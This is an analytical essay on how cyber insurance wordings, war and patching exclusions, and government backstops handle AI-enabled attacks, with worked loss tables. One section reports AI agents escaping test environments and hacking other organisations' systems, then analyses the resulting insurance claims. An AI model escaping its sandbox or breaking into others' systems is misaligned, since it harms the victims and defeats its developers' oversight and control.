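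RAND identified the silent insurers by elimination, using filings from insurers that sell standard, regulated policies. Surplus lines insurers, which write almost two-thirds of US cyber premiums, generally don't have to file their wording. The study is therefore better evidence about general liability and similar policies than about cyber insurance. Its data on harm also mostly cover problems other than extortion. Of 713 public incidents involving generative AI, 84% concerned misinformation and deepfakes, while 60% of 249 lawsuits concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models.

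The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent cover and largely unpriced, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC benefits if insurers and their customers worry about this. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are less worried in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that existing liability policies already cover much of the harm from AI. They expect policies that explicitly cover AI to grow as cyber insurance did.

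When a cyber policy doesn't mention AI, the omission mostly favours the customer in extortion claims. The Tokio Marine HCC policy defines a security breach as unauthorised access to the customer's systems, whatever tool the intruder used. To apply an exclusion for AI-powered attacks, an insurer would have to prove which tool the criminals used, often from incomplete evidence. RAND treats AI partly as a way to strengthen existing attacks. If most criminals soon use it somewhere in their work, excluding it would remove most of the cover that customers buy the policy for.

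This is why promises of AI cover differ in value. Coalition's wording mainly confirms that an AI-assisted attack counts as an attack. AXA XL's cyber endorsement, which Life Insurance International describes, adds new cover for firms that build their own AI. It covers the cost of cleaning up training data that an attacker has corrupted, as well as claims alleging that the firm used copyrighted data without permission.

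### One attack on 2,000 firms

Suppose AI agents break into 2,000 firms in a dozen countries through a flaw published a week earlier. The agents steal data and halt operations at some of the firms. Several governments suspect a foreign state, but none has said so officially. One victim has a policy with a $10 million limit and has lost $1 million above its retention. The table shows what its insurer would pay under each clause taken alone.

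| Clause in the policy | Does it apply? | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| War exclusion No. 4 | Only if the attack was part of a war or crippled the firm's country | $1 million if not |
| 2023 war exclusion No. 2, with a $250,000 limit for other state attacks | If the insurer proves a state was behind it | $250,000 |
| The same clause with the limit left blank | If the insurer proves a state was behind it | Nothing |
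| Cap on widespread events, with Westchester's numbers | Very probably | $500,000 |
| Houston Casualty's exclusion | If 150 of the insurer's other customers are victims | Nothing |
| 30-day or 45-day patching clause | No, the flaw is a week old | $1 million |
| 5-day patching clause (invented) | Yes | Nothing |
| Exclusion for AI use by the customer | No | $1 million |
| Exclusion for AI use by anyone | Yes | Nothing |

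The war clauses could delay payment even if they don't apply in the end. About seven months passed after NotPetya before reports emerged that American intelligence blamed the Russian military. Under the 2021 model clause, an insurer that reasonably inferred a state was responsible could withhold payment for that long. A firm that has lost $1 million and can't borrow may not survive the wait. *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, suggests that insurers may pay for investigators and other urgent help immediately while reserving the right to refuse the claim later.

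AI could make this worse if, as Murphy and Stone expect, it makes attackers harder to trace. Because the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, an attack that nobody can trace should eventually be covered, but the policyholder is worse off while waiting for payment. Harder attribution also makes war exclusions less useful to insurers, which gives them a reason to prefer clauses that depend on the number of victims.

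Patching clauses raise a similar problem. If a tenth of the firms still exposed install an update each day, as in the earlier example, about 48% are still exposed after a week. A firm breached at that point would keep its cover under a clause allowing 30 days to patch, but lose it under one allowing 5. Faster attacks tempt insurers to shorten the period, but they also mean that more of the firms refused cover would have been no slower to patch than others.

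### When a developer's own agent breaks in

An AI system can also attack an organisation without a criminal directing it. Reuters (December 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The companies' insurance arrangements for those incidents are not public, but the Tokio Marine HCC wording shows how a typical cyber policy might respond.

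Because someone or something gained unauthorised access to the victim's systems, the victim's policy should pay for the investigation, the notices to customers and the lost income. The victim's insurer could then try to recover the money from the developer.

The developer's own policy is a worse fit because its liability cover mainly concerns breaches of the developer's systems, and here the agent broke into somebody else's. The policy also covers failing to stop malicious code from spreading to an outsider's computers, which might apply if the agent used such code but probably not if it logged in with a password it had found. If the agent copied personal data, the insurer could cite an exclusion for unlawful collection of information "by or on behalf of" the policyholder, though the policy would still pay some legal costs.

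The policy also excludes deliberate wrongdoing by an insured person, a term that includes any "agent" working under the company's supervision. The drafters almost certainly meant people, but an insurer could argue that a program that chose to break in was an agent acting deliberately. The developer would answer that software can't commit a wilful act. Finally, the policy excludes government action other than privacy proceedings. Reuters reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, and the developers would probably have to pay the cost of those themselves.

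Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that losses caused by AI agents don't fit neatly into cyber, professional liability, product liability or directors' cover. A developer might claim under all four and find a gap in each. EconoFact reports that AI companies have struggled to buy enough insurance and that some have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Large developers may be able to do that, but a small firm that adapts someone else's agent and runs it on a customer's network may not be able to pay for the damage.

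*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also argues that exclusions act as regulation. Many US businesses can't do what they can't insure, so insurers that exclude AI from coverage restrict its use without setting any standards that a careful company could meet.

### Who bears the rest

Exclusions matter less to most small firms than having no policy at all. Suppose the 2,000 victims are mostly small, and that they have insurance at the middle of the ranges Swiss Re estimates for firms of their size. Ignoring retentions and exclusions, the losses would divide like this:

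| Yearly revenue | Firms hit | Share insured | Loss per firm | Total loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 1,500 | 7.5% | $100,000 | $150 million | $11 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | 400 | 15% | $1 million | $400 million | $60 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 100 | 45% | $3 million | $300 million | $135 million |

Insurers would pay about $206 million of the $850 million, or 24%, before any exclusions. If every policy had 50% coinsurance for widespread events, they would pay 12%. Only about 220 of the 2,000 firms have policies, so Houston Casualty's exclusion would take effect only if one insurer covered more than two-thirds of those 220. If half the firms had policies, an insurer covering about 15% of the insured firms would reach the threshold. Selling cyber insurance to more small firms would therefore make this kind of exclusion more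 likely to apply.

Large companies can also lack cover. The insurance press reported that Jaguar Land Rover hadn't finished arranging a cyber policy when it was attacked in 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyber events, put the cost to the country at about £1.9 billion, much of it borne by suppliers and dealers. A policy with a $120 million limit, the average for large US companies, would have paid only about 5% of that.

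A policy like Tokio Marine HCC's would not have helped many of the suppliers, because it covers income lost when a firm's IT or outsourcing provider fails, but not when the firm's biggest customer stops buying. The British government offered to guarantee a loan of up to £1.5 billion to the carmaker, so taxpayers took on part of the risk without setting any conditions beforehand.

Under a government backstop, insurers would pay losses up to a total agreed in advance, and the government would cover some or all of the losses above it, much as the United States has shared terrorism losses with insurers since the attacks of September 2001. The main argument for a backstop is that it would reduce the cost of capital. In the earlier example of a one-in-50-year event, the insurer had to charge $10,000 a policy before expenses, and $4,800 of that paid for keeping $600 million ready. A government can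 borrow after a disaster, so it doesn't need to keep the money ready. If it charged insurers only the event's average cost, the price would fall to $5,200, and more mid-market firms might buy.

A backstop could also replace some exclusions, because insurers would have less need to cap coverage of widespread events if they knew the most they could lose. Chubb has argued since 2021 that such events could exceed the industry's capacity. In *A better way to define and insure systemic cyber events*, it cites a US government estimate that a single event could cost between $2.8 billion and $1 trillion. That range runs from about a sixth of a year's worldwide cyber premiums to about 60 times a year's premiums.

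That wide range is also the best argument against a backstop, because nobody could work out a fair charge for one. If the government charged too little, taxpayers would subsidise insurers and their customers, and insurers would have less reason to be careful. In the earlier example, spreading customers among different suppliers more than halved the charge for mass events, mostly by reducing the capital the insurer needed. An insurer that relied on the government for that capital would save much less by spreading its customers.

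The government would also take on the disputes over wording. Someone would have to decide which break-ins belonged to one event, whether a state was behind them and whether that mattered. A trigger based on the total loss, as in Carnegie's proposal for exclusions, would remove the need for attribution, but someone would still have to decide which losses to count.

A backstop for insurers also pays only for insured losses. In the example, that leaves out almost 1,800 of the 2,000 firms, unless cheaper policies persuade many of them to buy. The government could require banks or large customers to insist that these firms buy cover, or it could pay uninsured victims directly. Direct payments would reach the small firms sooner, but would also give them less reason to buy insurance or install updates on time.
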